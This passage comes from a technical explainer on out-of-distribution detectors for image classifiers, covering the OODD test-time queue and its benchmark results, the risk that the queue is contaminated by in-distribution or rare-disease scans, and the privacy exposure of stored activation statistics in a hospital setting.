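All five detectors do little better than guessing on near-OOD inputs when the ID set includes altered images. ASH and SCALE use no ID statistics, so outdated statistics can't explain their drop in performance. The altered images change the activations, and the detectors can't distinguish this change from a new class.

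Milder changes do less harm. Regmi also blurred the test images slightly without retuning the detectors. On ResNet-50, SCALE's far-OOD FPR95 rose from 21.4% to 29.7%, AdaSCALE's from 17.8% to 28.1% and OptFS's from 25.7% to 30.3%. The increase was smallest for OptFS, which stores 100 averages from ID data, and largest for AdaSCALE, which still had the lowest FPR95. AdaSCALE may be more sensitive to blur because it measures how activations respond to small pixel changes.

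The hospital can quickly collect 99 scans from the new scanner as a small calibration set, which helps it adapt its threshold. But these scans can't restore the AUROC of a score such as energy, because they change only the threshold.

### Reference stores built from test inputs

Some detectors adapt by storing inputs they encounter in use. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *OODD*, present one that keeps suspected OOD inputs and gives lower scores to new inputs that resemble them. It works as follows:

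1. Store activation vectors from the training images, using the crops that the network classifies most confidently.
2. Set up a second store of limited size, called a queue, and start it with crops that the network classifies with low confidence.
3. For each new input, compute the cosine similarity to its *K*-th closest vector in the ID store.
4. If this similarity is lower than that of the least suspicious entry in a full queue, replace that entry with the new input.
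5. The score is the similarity from step 3 minus the similarity to the fifth-closest vector in the queue.

OODD doesn't reduce the need for in-distribution data. On ImageNet, it stores vectors for half of the training images, which take up about 5.2 GB. Its queue adds 17 MB.

| ID set | Near-OOD, nearest neighbour | Near-OOD, OODD | Far-OOD, nearest neighbour | Far-OOD, OODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
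| CIFAR-10 | 34.0 | 36.0 | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.2 | 57.0 | 53.7 | 24.7 |
| ImageNet-200 | 60.2 | 53.7 | 27.3 | 20.9 |
| ImageNet | 70.9 | 71.4 | 34.1 | 27.6 |

*FPR95 in %.*

The queue helps most with far-OOD inputs, which the ID store can already identify fairly well. Near-OOD inputs overlap more with ID inputs, so the detector is less likely to put the right ones in the queue. Yang and colleagues also added the queue to the energy score, which needs no ID store. This raised AUROC from 79.8% to 87.7% on CIFAR-100's far-OOD sets, but by only about a point or less on ImageNet.

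The main danger is that in-distribution (ID) inputs enter the queue. Yang and colleagues found that a very large queue made detection worse for this reason. When out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are rare, even a moderate queue can have the same problem. In one experiment, they mixed 100 OOD images with 10,000 ID images from ImageNet-200. Their usual queue for that dataset holds 2,048 images, so if test images filled it, at least 1,948 of them would be ID.

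Patients with rare diseases would be at particular risk. Suppose a rare-disease scan has a similarity of 0.60 to the ID store and 0.30 to the queue, so its score is 0.30. If five similar scans enter the queue because of their low ID similarity, the next patient's similarity to the queue might rise to 0.80, and the score would fall to −0.20. Each rejection would make the detector more likely to reject the next patient. A doctor could prevent this by checking scans before they enter the queue.

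An input's score also depends on the inputs before it. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, Yang and colleagues presented textures, scenes and house numbers in different orders. The FPR95 for house numbers was 8.1% when they came first, 18.7% when they came last and 51.8% without the queue. The method still helped after the OOD inputs changed, but a threshold set with one queue may not work with the next one.

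### Privacy of stored statistics

If the hospital computes statistics from its own scans and keeps them on its own computers, it discloses nothing to anyone else. The risk of disclosure is greater when a vendor distributes statistics with its network, or when someone steals the detector's files.

An attacker might try to find out whether a particular person's scan was in the data (membership inference) or reconstruct an image from its activations (feature inversion). The privacy case for ClaFR isn't based on measurements of either attack, so it doesn't show how much privacy a user gains by avoiding stored statistics. Some of the risks still follow from what the detectors store.

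A nearest-neighbour store makes membership inference easy. An attacker who has the network, the store and a copy of a patient's scan can run the scan through the network and look for an identical vector. Removing names from the store doesn't prevent this, and if the store covers only patients with one disease, a match reveals the diagnosis.

A class mean hides individuals better, but not completely. Suppose the attacker knows the average activations for a disease in the general population and wants to know whether a patient contributed to the hospital's mean. The attacker can check whether the hospital's mean departs from the population average in the same direction as the patient's activations do. If activations are Gaussian and vary equally in *m* independent directions, and the mean comes from *n* scans, the AUROC of this test is about

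Φ(√(*m*/(2*n*)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *m* = 50, it is about 87% for 20 scans, 69% for 100 and 56% for 1,000. Means for rare diseases therefore reveal the most about each patient.

Updates can reveal more than a single mean. An attacker who sees the mean of *n* scans, and then the mean after one more patient joins, can recover that patient's activations exactly by subtracting *n* times the old mean from (*n* + 1) times the new one. The same subtraction on a ranked profile gives the patient's activations in sorted order, but not which unit produced each one. ReAct's cap is a single number computed from all the activations together, so it reveals far less.

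Feature inversion is harder to judge without experiments. Chen and colleagues' synthetic images show that someone can reconstruct rough pictures of each class from a network alone, so some risk remains even if the hospital stores no statistics. Unlike those pictures, a stored activation vector comes from one patient's scan. An attacker could adjust an artificial image until it produced the same vector, but many different images may produce that vector, so the result might not resemble the scan. The hospital would have to test this attack on its own network before treating stored activations as anonymous.
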